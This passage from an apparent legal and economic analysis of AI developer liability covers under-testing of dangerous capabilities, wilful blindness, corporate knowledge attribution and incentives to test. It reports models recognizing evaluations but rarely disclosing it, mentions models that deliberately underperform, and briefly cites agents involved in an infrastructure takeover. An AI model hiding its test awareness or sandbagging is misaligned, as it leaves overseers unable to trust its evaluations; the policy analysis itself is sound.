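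Developers also cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. IAPS reports that when AISI tested an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% of tests and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. A developer that only searched the transcripts for remarks about being tested would have missed most of the cases in which the model recognized a test. Now that these figures are published, a reasonable developer would do more than that before relying on a low score, and one that didn't would be open to a claim of negligence.

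### Deliberate under-testing

A developer that wants a low score can also under-test the model deliberately, by allowing too few attempts, taking away its tools or stopping the test early. This is harder to excuse than an honest failure to bring out the model's full abilities.

The number of attempts alone can decide the result. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts will usually pass a task if it gets sixteen, as in OpenAI's Cyber Range, but only 27% of the time if it gets three. A tester who has seen the model in practice runs can therefore nearly choose the outcome by setting the number of attempts. Tools also matter, because a model that cannot run code cannot check whether its attack works.

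Stopping a test early may leave no final score. Suppose the threshold is 60%, the model has solved 13 of the first 20 tasks, and a manager ends the test. The company can truthfully say that it has no completed result, but a court could consider the 13 successes when deciding what the people who saw them knew.

Whether a weak test amounts to wilful blindness depends first on what the staff already believed. Suppose the head of testing thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has the dangerous ability, and runs a poor test because nobody has time for a good one. That may be negligent, but it isn't wilful blindness, because nobody thought the model was likely to have the ability.

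Suppose the head of testing, after weeks of watching the model, puts the chance that it has the ability at 80%. On the good test from the earlier example, where only 10% of capable models score low, a low score would bring that estimate down to about 31%. The company instead runs the test without tools, so that 60% of capable models score low, as do 90% of incapable ones. A low score then leaves the estimate at about 73%. The head of testing should still think the model probably has the ability, and the company has passed up a test that might have given good reason to change that opinion.

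The company also removed the tools deliberately. Its position would resemble that of Pentalpha, the fryer manufacturer that withheld information from its own lawyer. An outside tester who receives a model without its tools can write an honest report that is as useless as that lawyer's opinion. Unlike Pentalpha, though, a developer can usually offer an innocent motive, because tools take engineers' time and every extra attempt costs money.

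### Telling avoidance from a tight schedule

The most useful evidence is probably what people had seen when they weakened the test. If a developer planned three attempts per task before anyone had used the model, it is hard to argue that the developer was avoiding bad news. It looks much worse if the developer planned sixteen attempts and somebody cut them to three the day after the model did alarmingly well in a practice run.

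A court should also compare the danger test with the tests the company wanted the model to do well on. A launch announcement might quote a programming score the model achieved with every available tool and many attempts. If the company gave the model one attempt and no tools on a weapons test, a tight budget would not explain the difference. The budget would be a believable reason if the company had cut all its testing by half, including the tests that help sell the model.

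The amount of time saved by skipping a test also matters. Few people would expect a developer to delay a release for six months to run one more study, but a tight schedule doesn't adequately explain skipping a check that takes an afternoon. If the schedule was the reason, the developer would normally run the missing test once it had time. Messages from the period may provide direct evidence, if somebody admitted to not wanting the result.

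Openness about a test's limits is evidence against avoidance. METR's summaries of its tests on two Anthropic models disclose such limits. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of the hardest software tasks it had, which it called a minimal set, and wrote that it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access, ran a small number of tests, and relied mostly on other information, including 212 benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied.

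Anthropic has also disclosed weaknesses in its own tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's account of a trial in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology problems. No team's report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The company added that teams had "significant operational issues", which it linked to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model's ability. Those issues may have lowered the scores, so a developer that wanted a falsely reassuring result would have had good reason not to disclose them.

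Disclosing a test's limits does not excuse a company that weakened the test on purpose, and the disclosure would also help to prove that the company was aware of the remaining risk. The published text may also differ from the first draft. METR (2026) drafted the summary of its work on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic then had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the result. That arrangement can protect confidential information and correct mistakes, but a plaintiff should still ask for the draft, because a deleted warning about a weak test would be far better evidence than the weak test itself.

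### What would settle the question

Telling whether a model is holding back is partly a research problem. Taylor and colleagues' game would have to be repeated with many more models and several teams before an expert could give a jury a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Some of those models should be ones that began to underperform without anyone training them to, and researchers would first have to find them.

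Better access for outside testers would help sooner. METR tested Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 through an API, which normally lets a tester question a model but not retrain it or inspect its internal activity. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that outside evaluators need access to models' internals, and that without it governments may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Haroen and colleagues want developers to let independent evaluators train the models. An outsider could then use the one-answer method and report a score without relying on the developer's word.

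More realistic tests would reduce evaluation awareness. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setting in which none of the models tried could reliably tell the test records from those of real use. That setting tested behaviour, and a series of questions about weapons would be much harder to disguise.

A court can more easily settle whether the developer held back than whether the model did, provided the developer keeps the right records. Before testing starts, the developer could write down the number of attempts, the tools and the conditions for stopping early, then log every change, who made it and why. A proper test of the saved model during a lawsuit would show what the model could do and how much effort the developer had avoided, but not what anyone believed at the time. For that, the court would need estimates the staff made before the test. If the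 head of testing had written down 80%, and the log showed that a manager cut the attempts from sixteen to one the next day without giving a reason, a jury could reasonably find wilful blindness.

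## Whose knowledge counts, and what the documents show

A company has no mind of its own, so courts need a rule for deciding which employees' knowledge counts as the company's, and whether they can combine what different employees knew. If the head of testing thinks a model is very probably dangerous, and a manager who never heard this cuts its test short, the company looks wilfully blind, even though no single employee both held that belief and avoided confirming it.

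### Employees and senior managers

American federal courts generally treat a company as knowing whatever any employee, however junior, learns in the course of their work. For most ordinary crimes, section 2.07 of the *Model Penal Code* instead requires proof that the board or a "high managerial agent" committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated the offence. Such an agent has duties important enough that their conduct can fairly be taken to represent company policy. A head of testing who can stop a release might qualify, but someone who only runs the tests would not.

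English courts traditionally looked for the company's "directing mind and will", which usually meant its directors and top executives. In *Tesco Supermarkets v. Nattrass* (1972), a shop charged full price for washing powder that Tesco had advertised at a discount. Tesco escaped conviction because the shop manager who made the mistake was too junior to count as the company. In 2023, Parliament widened the rule for economic crimes to cover senior managers who run a substantial part of a business. A narrower rule favours large developers because their leaders are furthest from the tests.

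### Adding up what employees know

In a large company, sometimes no one person knows all the relevant facts. The leading American case on this problem is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

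The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew in the course of their work. If three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew the whole rule. The jury convicted the bank on all 31 counts, although McDonough and two head tellers were not convicted. The appeals court upheld the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their employees and should not be able to plead innocence because no single employee had all of it.

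Prosecutors also had to prove that the bank broke the law wilfully. Jurors had to find either that one employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". They could not combine several employees' partial intent to find wilfulness. To judge whether the bank had been indifferent, they could consider how it had taught its staff the rule, checked on them and responded to warnings.

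The evidence of knowledge was strong even without combining what different employees knew. A former teller, Simona Wong, testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". A memo to every branch manager and head teller had also required them to report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day. The case is therefore a weaker precedent for convicting a company where nobody understood what was happening.

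Other courts have refused to go as far. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactively contaminated material and promised that it had no conflicts of interest, but it was also working with companies involved in that recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, and the trial judge told the jury to treat everything SAIC's employees knew as one "collective pool". In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, threw out the verdict on those claims because the instruction allowed the jury to find fraud even if nobody at SAIC knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts.

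The D.C. Circuit thought this would turn negligence into fraud. It distinguished the Boston case partly on the ground that guilt there had depended on the wrongful intent of particular employees. That description is narrower than the instruction the First Circuit had approved, which also let the jury convict for organisational indifference. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the government could still win by showing that one employee knew enough, or that SAIC had organised itself in a way that amounted to deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. The court also upheld the breach of contract verdict, which did not require proof of what anyone knew.

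Investors face similar resistance from courts. The law firm Goodwin (2026) described a recent securities case that the plaintiff lost on every count. The court required a single corporate official to have the guilty state of mind, and did not accept one "aggregated from the collective knowledge of the corporation's officers and employees".

### Three people and one release

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model can break into well-defended networks. The model then scores low on the main test. A sound test would give low scores to 10% of capable models and 90% of incapable ones.

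Helen, the executive who approves the release, reads a one-page summary that gives the score. Owen, an engineer, knows that a broken tool impaired the test, so 60% of capable models would have scored low on it. Nadia, a tester, believes the test was sound, but in a practice run she watched the model get past defences she had expected to stop it. Capable models produce runs like that five times as often as incapable ones. The three never discuss any of this.

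| Person | What they know | Chance the model has the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Helen | The low score | 10% |
| Nadia | The low score and the alarming run | 36% |
| Owen | The low score and the broken tool | 40% |
| Nobody | All of it | 77% |

If only senior managers' knowledge counts, the company knew only of the 10% chance that Helen knew about. If any employee's knowledge counts, it knew of a 40% chance, which is still hard to call a high probability, and it also knew that its test was broken. Knowing about the broken test would matter if the company had announced that its testing was thorough, but under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, one person, perhaps Owen, would need to have known about both the broken test and the announcement.

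Under the rule from the Boston case, the company knew everything in the table. A prosecutor would say that it was therefore aware of a 77% chance, but that stretches the precedent. The bank's employees each knew part of a rule, and anyone could have understood the whole by reading the parts together. The 77% comes from a calculation that nobody at the company did, using estimates that experts would dispute. Adding up the facts shows that the company had good evidence for believing the chance was 77%, but not that anybody believed it. A court would do better to treat the 77% as constructive knowledge.

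Recklessness has the same problem, because Owen was aware of a large risk but did not approve the release, and Helen approved it without being aware of how large the risk was. Negligence would be easier for victims to prove, since a reasonable developer would ask its testers whether anything had gone wrong. If Helen had told the testing team to send her only scores so that she could deny knowing the rest, that would be evidence of her own deliberate ignorance, and a court would not need to combine her knowledge with Owen's.

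In the Hugging Face attack, the OpenAI staff who had seen the agents' message board were not the leaders who dealt with the takeover of Artifactory. If any employee's knowledge counts, OpenAI knew about the board. It is harder to show that OpenAI understood what the board and the takeover meant together, unless somebody knew about both. California's Civil Code helps the state because it generally treats an employer as having notice of what its employees know and should, with ordinary care, have passed on. The argument would then be about whether the staff who saw the board should have told the people who handled the takeover.

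### Perrier's measure of corporate knowledge

A company that can search all its records in seconds has less excuse for failing to connect Nadia's notes with Owen's. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, builds a formal measure on this idea, treating what a company knows as what it can find out quickly and reliably. Each way of finding something out gets a score between 0 and 1:

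score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + cost ÷ reference cost)

The cost is usually time, and the reference cost is the amount that seems reasonable in the circumstances. The company's overall score for a fact is the score of its highest-scoring available method. If that score reaches a chosen cut-off, the company has at least constructive knowledge, whether or not anyone used the method. The company has actual knowledge only if it used a method that scores high enough even under cautious assumptions about the method's errors. Perrier would call a company reckless if it relied on a method it knew was unreliable.

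Suppose Owen could repair the tool and repeat the test in one day, and the new result would be wrong 10% of the time. With a reference time of ten days, the score is 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.82. Perrier uses a cut-off of 0.7 in simulations, so by that standard the company should have known whether the model had the ability. If the reference time is one day, the score falls to 0.45, which is below the cut-off, so the company would not be expected to have known. The formula is useful because both sides have to state their assumptions, but a court would still have to choose the reference time and the cut-off, and those choices can decide the case.

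On this account, wilful blindness involves a company deliberately not running a cheap and reliable test. In one of Perrier's examples, a data scientist working on a drug trial notices signs of a serious side effect. A simple statistical test would settle the matter, but her manager, who fears for the drug's approval, tells her to stick to the agreed plan. A developer's manager could similarly tell Owen to stick to the plan rather than repeat the hacking test.

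The score alone cannot prove wilful blindness, because it measures how easily the company could have learned the answer, not whether Owen's manager already thought bad news was highly probable.

Perrier also sometimes confuses the reliability of a test with its result. In an example about a medical device, a reliable monitoring system finds that the device fails too often, and Perrier gives the company a low score because the safety claim turned out to be false. By the paper's own formula, the score should stay high because the system was quick and accurate. Developers could easily make the same mistake with a dangerous-capability evaluation, where a bad test can produce a reassuring result.

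Perrier's simulations are about searching records, and the paper calls them toy models. Two imaginary companies had the same 62 documents, some of which used euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price fixing. A keyword search missed the relevant documents in two of four tasks, while an AI system that searched by meaning succeeded in all four, scoring about 0.83 on each. The results suggest that "nobody put the pieces together" will become a weaker excuse for AI developers, who have better tools for connecting information than almost anyone else. They do not show how well a company could test a model for dangerous abilities.

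### The records a court would want

Test transcripts could show whether the model failed because it lacked the ability, refused the task or had a broken tool. They would not show that anyone had noticed, as OpenAI's logs from before the Hugging Face attack illustrate. A plaintiff also needs records of who opened a file, who received a message and when.

Failed and discarded runs are easy to overlook. Testers often have a good reason to discard a run, such as a broken tool. But it would look bad if the company had kept the low score from Owen's crippled test and discarded a high score because of a smaller fault. To spot this, a court would need a list of every run and the reason for each exclusion.

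The release memo shows what information the decision-maker had. If the memo recorded Owen's objection and Helen's response, the company could no longer deny knowing about the broken tool, but it could argue that she had considered the risk and had sensible reasons for overruling him. One person's objection would not prove her wrong. If the memo omitted an objection, that would raise the question of who left it out and whether Helen had asked for a version without bad news.

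A system card contains some of this information, but the developer writes it for the public after deciding what to say. Although the card for GPT-6 Astra is fairly candid about OpenAI's tests, a court would still want the records behind it.

| Internal record | What it could prove | What the Astra card offers |
|---|---|---|
| Dated test plan and thresholds | Whether anyone moved the threshold after seeing results | Thresholds, with the basis for some of them |
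| Log of elicitation | How hard the testers tried, and why they stopped | An outline of methods, and a statement that scores are lower bounds |
| Transcripts | Why the model failed | A count of refusals; the biology questions are secret |
| List of all runs | Whether the published score was typical | The scores OpenAI chose to report |
| Release memo | Who decided, and for what reasons | The conclusion that Astra should count as High "precautionarily" |
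| Recorded dissent | Who disagreed, and whether anyone replied | The company's own doubts about its tests |
| Record of who read what | When a particular person learned something | Proof of what the company knew by the date of publication |

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest that developers also tell governments, independent experts and one another about near misses and times when their internal safety procedures failed or nobody followed them. To write such a report, the company in the example might have had to ask why Owen's warning had not reached Helen.

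### Stated assumptions and safety cases

Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. A developer would have to explain, for instance, why it believes it has considered every important way the model could cause harm. If it relies on early warning signs, it would also have to explain why a dangerous ability could not appear before those signs do. It could withhold details that would help an attacker.

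In the example, someone would have had to write that the hacking test had brought out the model's full ability, and to justify this they would probably have had to ask Owen. If he had told them about the tool and they had made the claim anyway, the document would be strong evidence of dishonesty or recklessness. The document would be much less useful if the developer copied the same vague assumptions into every report. Barnett and Thiergart want development to stop when a developer cannot justify its assumptions, and they believe many assumptions cannot be well justified today. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to overstate their confidence, so the outside review is essential.

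A safety case could help more to show who knew what. In the usual process described by Buhl and colleagues, the developer writes the argument, a reviewer examines it, and decision-makers such as the board receive it. The developer has to state how confident it is in each claim and supply the evidence, including the methods behind each evaluation. With a safety case, Helen would have had more than a one-page summary, and the reviewer might have noticed the broken tool.

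Their sketch of a safety case aims for a chance of less than one in ten million per year that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. No test of 50 tasks could support such a precise claim, and plaintiffs could easily challenge a developer that signed one without much better evidence. A court would learn more from an honest estimate of 1%, with reasons, than from a tiny number chosen because it sounded safe.

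### Lawyers, deleted files and whistleblowers

Attorney-client privilege lets companies keep some communications with their lawyers secret. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what ordinary employees tell a company's lawyers so the lawyers can advise it. But it does not cover the underlying facts. Owen might not have to reveal what he told the legal department about the test, but a plaintiff's lawyer could ask him under oath whether the tool was broken. Copying a lawyer into an engineering discussion does not usually make it privileged.

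Privilege is also awkward for a company that wants to prove good faith. If OpenAI argued that its lawyers had approved its reading of the *Preparedness Framework* before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, it would generally have to disclose their advice. It could not show the court one helpful email and withhold the rest of the discussion.

Routine deletion may be a bigger problem, because a company may have ordinary reasons to delete test transcripts, which take up a lot of space. In federal civil cases, a company must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it is in a lawsuit or should expect one. If it fails to, and nobody can replace the lost records, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order measures to undo the harm to the other side. But the judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were damaging only if the company meant to deprive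 the other side of them. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

Under these rules, if the company in the example automatically deletes transcripts after 90 days, it may have lawfully deleted the evidence of the broken tool by the time an attacker uses the model eight months after its release. Legislators could close this gap by requiring developers to keep test records and a saved copy of the model for several years after a release.

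A company's behaviour after an incident can also be evidence of its earlier attitude. The Bank of New England learned in August 1984 that McDonough was under investigation but did not file the missing reports for another nine months. The First Circuit allowed the jury to consider this delay when deciding whether the bank had been indifferent before then. If a developer discovered Owen's broken tool after an attack and still did not repeat the test, a jury could likewise infer that it had been indifferent earlier.

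Whistleblowers can supply information missing from the files. Simona Wong could tell the jury which head teller knew about the reporting rule and why she had ignored it, details unlikely to appear in any memo. Alabama's request for the names of OpenAI staff who had raised concerns looks like an attempt to find similar witnesses. But one employee may have seen only part of what happened. If Nadia truthfully testified that she had watched an alarming run, a jury might wrongly conclude that everyone knew what it meant.

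Internal reporting channels, such as the quarterly reports to officers and directors that Illinois will require, also affect whose knowledge counts as the company's. Once Helen has received Owen's report, a court can attribute knowledge of its contents to the company without a theory of collective knowledge. But because the reports are quarterly, a developer could release a model weeks before the report reached anyone senior.

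### Whether good records protect a careful developer

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough records make AI development safer and reduce a responsible developer's legal exposure. The argument draws mainly on other industries. Makers of aircraft software have to document it throughout its life, which gives them more certainty about what the law expects. A study of nuclear power, based on work with judges, lawyers and insurers, found that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get.

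Kolt and colleagues warn that disclosing safety information could increase a developer's exposure. They propose safe harbours, which would legally protect companies that take part in a reporting scheme.

The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because American law caps what a nuclear operator can owe after an accident and no such cap protects AI developers in general. Kierans and colleagues recommend a cap for developers that earn a safety certificate, which would reduce what they could owe whatever their records contained. They do not compare AI developers that kept good records with those that did not, and there have been too few trials for anyone to do so.

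Part of their own argument also shows why a company's lawyers might worry. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found tugboat owners careless for not having working radios, even though most tugs had none. They think a court could similarly hold developers to the voluntary guidelines of NIST, the US standards agency, which suggest having a plan to halt development of a model that is too risky. They believe many developers have no such plan and may already be breaching their duty of care. A developer would be easier to sue if it had publicly promised to follow the guidelines.

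Who benefits from good records probably depends on who has to prove what. An empty file helps the company if a prosecutor must prove that Helen knew of a danger, but it could lead to a conviction if the company must prove that it took reasonable precautions, as it would under Slabe's proposed offence. An ordinary negligence case falls between the two, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof but the company will want to show that it was careful. Records help the company most when they show that somebody followed up a warning. If Owen reported the broken tool and the company repeated the test the next day, his report is excellent evidence for the defence, but it is probably the plaintiff's best evidence if nobody replied.

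Insurers may be the first to find out whether Kierans and colleagues are right, since they could compare claims against developers that keep detailed records with claims against similar developers that don't. They would have to account for the fact that careful companies tend to keep better records and might have fewer accidents anyway.

Legislators could settle attribution sooner by naming the people whose knowledge counts, such as the head of testing and whoever approves the release, and by requiring staff to send them any serious doubts about a test before the model is released. Owen and Nadia would each write down their estimate and reasons, and Helen would sign to confirm that she had read them. If she understood what the two reports meant together and approved the release anyway, the plaintiff could identify a single official with the relevant knowledge, which the strictest courts require.

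## How penalties for knowing can reward not testing

If the law punishes companies for knowing about a danger but not for failing to look for it, a developer can be better off not testing, because it then has no result to explain to a jury. Economists have studied this effect since at least the 1980s, mostly for ordinary products, and their work helps show which legal rules discourage testing.

### One AI model under several rules

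Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new AI model is dangerous. If it is, releasing it without extra safeguards will cause $200 million of harm on average. Safeguards costing $100 million would prevent all of that harm, and a test costing $5 million would show for certain whether the model needs them.

Without the test, the cheapest option is to release the model as it is, which causes expected harm of $20 million (a 10% chance of $200 million). With the test, the developer spends $5 million on the test and, one time in ten, another $100 million, for an average of $15 million. Testing saves society $5 million on average.

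Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm, so it faces the same costs as society. It tests, because testing would cost it $15 million, compared with $20 million if it didn't test.

Now suppose the developer owes damages only if it knew the model was dangerous. Testing still costs $15 million, because a developer that finds the danger will buy the safeguards to avoid paying $200 million. But not testing costs it nothing, since a developer that sees only a 10% chance of danger does not know the model is dangerous. So it skips the test and leaves the expected harm of $20 million to the victims.

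The developer would choose to test if the expected fine for not testing were above $15 million. If regulators caught only half of the developers that skipped the test, the fine would have to be above $30 million. On these invented figures, SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too low, while a penalty of $1 million a day, as in the FRONTIER Act, could be enough after a few weeks. The law would also have to say what counts as a test, or the developer could spend $1 million on one too weak to find anything.

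Under negligence, the result depends on what the court counts as careless. If it asks only whether the release was reasonable given what the developer knew, the developer again pays nothing for not testing, because nobody would expect a company to spend $100 million to avoid $20 million of expected harm. If the court also considers it careless to skip a $5 million test that would have revealed the danger, skipping the test has an expected cost of $20 million, so the developer tests. This incentive to test is an advantage of judging developers by constructive rather than actual knowledge.

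### Shavell's results and what they assume

Shavell (1992) analysed this choice in general terms in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) summarise the results in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*. Strict liability leads people who might injure others to learn as much about the risk, and take as much care, as is best for society. Whether negligence does so depends on the details of the rule.

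A negligence rule can even encourage too much testing, as Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued in a related paper the same year, because someone who takes reasonable care does not pay for the harm that remains. Suppose the safeguards would still leave $50 million of harm and the test cost $8 million. Testing would then cost society $23 million on average, compared with $20 million for not testing. But a developer that tested and added safeguards when necessary would pay only $18 million on average, because the victims would bear the rest, so it would test anyway.

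These results apply to companies that care only about average costs, have no insurance, and can pay what they owe in full. If the developer would go bankrupt after paying $120 million of the $200 million, not testing would cost it only $12 million on average, and it would skip the test even under strict liability. The largest disasters are therefore a problem for this argument, as they are for Weil's.

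Bajtelsmit and Thistle add insurance and assume that companies dislike risk. In the example, a fair premium for the untested model would be $20 million. A developer that runs the test trades this certain cost for a 10% chance of paying $105 million and a 90% chance of paying $5 million. The average is lower, at $15 million, but a small company might still prefer the certain $20 million. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this danger "classification risk" and find that it can make a company better off not knowing, under either strict liability or negligence, even if the information is free. The largest AI developers can absorb a $105 million bill, so the problem is probably worse for smaller ones.

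### When companies must publish what they find

A duty to publish bad results can discourage testing even if nobody can sue. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) considers a seller who can test a product for free. If the seller may keep the result secret, buyers will suspect that silence hides bad news, so the seller might as well test and publish. If the law requires sellers to publish every result, and they all obey, silence means that the seller did not test. Buyers then have no reason to assume the worst, so the seller can safely skip the test.

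That argument holds only if testing is free and companies always comply. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) assumed that the cost of testing varies between companies, so only some would test. They found that companies test less when they have to publish the results.

Suppose customers will pay $100 for a product they know is safe, nothing for one they know is dangerous, and $90 for one with a 10% chance of being dangerous. Half the companies test, and only those with good results disclose them. About 18% of the products without disclosed results are then dangerous, so customers pay about $82 for them. A company that tests can charge $100 nine times out of ten and about $82 otherwise. That averages about $98, which is about $16 more than it would get without testing.

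If companies must publish every result, a company that tests can charge $100 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise. That averages $90, the same as a company that doesn't test gets, so it gains nothing by testing. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller analysis, testing still has some value under mandatory disclosure, because a company can set a better price once it knows the risk, but less than under voluntary disclosure.

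Mandatory disclosure may still be better, because customers learn about the dangers that companies do find. Polinsky and Shavell showed that either rule could be better for society. They reach the same conclusion under negligence, assuming that companies take enough care to avoid liability. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference, because customers who expect full compensation do not care how risky the product is.

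The analysis fits AI only partly, since it assumes that the people at risk are the customers. Someone who pays for programming help may keep paying even if the model could also help a stranger make a biological weapon. For dangers like this, developers probably worry less about losing customers than about what a regulator or court will do with a bad result. Polinsky and Shavell also point out that companies would no longer be discouraged from testing if the government could perfectly control how much they test. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers might bring the government closer to that, but they would have to judge whether the developer had tried hard enough.

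Stricter enforcement does not remove the problem. In *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017) studied companies that could hide a bad test result but risked being caught and fined. Stricter enforcement reduced concealment but also reduced testing, so the best policy might tolerate some concealment even if enforcement cost nothing. Unlike the simpler analyses, theirs allows for inconclusive tests. But it fines companies only for hiding a result and never treats an inconclusive test as proof that they knew of a danger, whereas an AI developer's inconclusive test might be treated that way.

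### An unclear result and a penalty for knowing

Return to strict liability, and suppose the $5 million test gives an unclear result 20% of the time, whether or not the model is dangerous. An unclear result leaves the chance of danger at 10%, so the developer releases the model and expects to pay $20 million in damages. The average cost of testing has three parts:

- $5 million for the test
- $8 million for safeguards, because 8% of the time the test clearly shows a danger
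- $4 million in damages after unclear results (20% of $20 million)

The total is $17 million. Noise makes the test less valuable, but the developer still runs it because not testing would cost $20 million.

However, the developer may also owe punitive damages if a jury decides that it knew of the danger or was reckless. A plaintiff's lawyer would call the unclear result a warning that the developer ignored. Suppose that filing such a result and releasing the model adds an expected penalty of $40 million, such as a 4% chance of paying $1 billion. The developer faces this penalty one time in five, which adds $8 million to the cost of testing. Testing now costs $25 million and not testing still costs $20 million, so the developer stops testing. It would stop even if all the unclear results came from harmless models and the test never missed a danger, because testing would still cost $23 million.

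| Rule | Test | Cost of testing | Cost of not testing | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Perfect | $15m | $20m | Yes |
| Liability only for known dangers | Perfect | $15m | $0 | No |
| The same, with a $16m expected fine for not testing | Perfect | $15m | $16m | Yes |
| Negligence that ignores failure to test | Perfect | $15m | $0 | No |
| Negligence that includes failure to test | Perfect | $15m | $20m | Yes |
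| Strict liability | Noisy | $17m | $20m | Yes |
| Strict liability plus a penalty for "knowing" | Noisy | $25m | $20m | No |

If the test is noisy, a penalty for knowing can undo the incentive to test that strict liability creates, because only a developer that tests can have an unclear result on file. Running the test would still save society $3 million. The penalty is not a loss to society, because it only moves money from the developer to someone else.

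The combination of noise and penalty is what matters. If *u* is the share of results that are unclear and *P* is the expected penalty after each one, in millions of dollars, the developer tests only if

*u* × (10 + *P*) < 5

A perfect test would save the developer $5 million. An unclear result costs it an extra $10 million before any penalty, because it expects to pay $20 million in damages instead of an average of $10 million for safeguards. With a $40 million penalty, the developer stops testing once more than 10% of results are unclear, whereas with no penalty it continues until half of them are.

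A much larger penalty would give the developer even more reason not to test, rather than make it more careful. With a penalty above $80 million, adding the safeguards after every unclear result would be cheaper than risking it. Testing would then cost the developer $33 million on average.

The argument depends on courts punishing a developer for an unclear result. If juries applied the "high probability" standard accurately, a 10% chance would not count as knowledge and this penalty would disappear. But a jury might still find the developer reckless or be swayed by hindsight. Developers may also overestimate the penalty, which would discourage testing as much as a real penalty would.

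Legislators could remove this disincentive to test by penalizing developers that don't test. In the example, a developer that does not test already expects to pay $20 million in damages, so an additional expected penalty of more than $5 million would be enough. Legislators could instead forbid plaintiffs to use an unclear result to prove that punitive damages were deserved, which would bring the cost of testing back to $17 million. But that would weaken the case against a developer that ignored a serious warning, so a penalty for not testing seems better where regulators can define a proper test.

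### Testing without writing it down

A developer might prefer to run the test but keep an unclear result out of the record. In the example, this costs $17 million, less than either recording the result or not testing. A penalty for knowing may therefore lead first to fewer frank memos rather than fewer tests.

In their October Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue that candour is good for safety but "terrible for litigation", because the companies that warn most honestly leave the most evidence that they could foresee the harm. VandeHei and Allen expect companies' general counsels to push hard for less candour, and call this the rational legal move. They also note that AI makes it easier for lawyers to search the records.

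Lawyers already give such advice in other industries. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes a legal guide that warns companies that a well-meaning engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible flaw may later help someone sue the company. The paper argues that developers will tend to suppress records of danger unless the law requires them to keep such records. It recommends requiring risk assessments and letting courts compare a defendant's documents with those of similar companies. Unusually sparse documentation would then make a developer look worse than its competitors instead of protecting it from lawsuits.

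Such a rule would help most with records that have a standard form, like test plans and scores. It is harder to force someone to write down a worry. Two developers might file equally long reports even if staff at one discuss anything alarming only by phone.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a similar problem in how insurers and the companies they cover respond to accidents. They sometimes prefer to bring in lawyers rather than safety engineers, and they hide what investigators find so it can't be used as evidence of negligence. Other companies then cannot learn from the accident. The paper says there is evidence of this in cyber insurance. It recommends disclosure requirements and an easy way to report incidents anonymously, but opposes giving companies blanket immunity in exchange for a safety certificate.

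Laws against misleading statements can also make companies say less. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an executive can avoid breaking that ban in interviews by never discussing the subject. The act limits this effect by making developers publish certain documents, but it does not require anyone to speak frankly about the risk in interviews.

But candour can help a defendant. VandeHei and Allen expect developers' lawyers to argue that the companies warned people often and worked to protect them. That argument is strongest when a developer added safeguards after publishing an alarming result, because it can show the jury both. If it changed nothing, the published result mainly helps the plaintiff.

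It is also hard to test an AI model without leaving a record, because the software normally logs what the model did and several people may see the results. Lawyers can more easily discourage developers from writing memos that explain what the results mean. If developers stop writing these memos, actual knowledge will become harder to prove. Negligence cases will be affected less, because an expert can interpret the logs afterwards.

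### Reasons to test anyway

The example leaves out developers' need to know what their models can do so that they can improve and sell them. If the test were worth more than $5 million to the engineers or sales staff, the developer would test despite the $40 million penalty. This motive is probably strongest in cybersecurity, because a model that finds flaws in software is useful to the people who fix them. Few customers would pay to learn how well a model can help a novice grow a pathogen, so the law may need to do more to encourage tests in biology.

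Reputation also gives developers a reason to keep testing. If a developer stopped reporting a test it used to run, people would notice, and investors and business customers might suspect bad news, much as the customers in the product-testing example distrust silent companies. But reputation does little to ensure that a test is thorough, because outsiders can see that a developer ran the test more easily than they can judge the quality of the elicitation.

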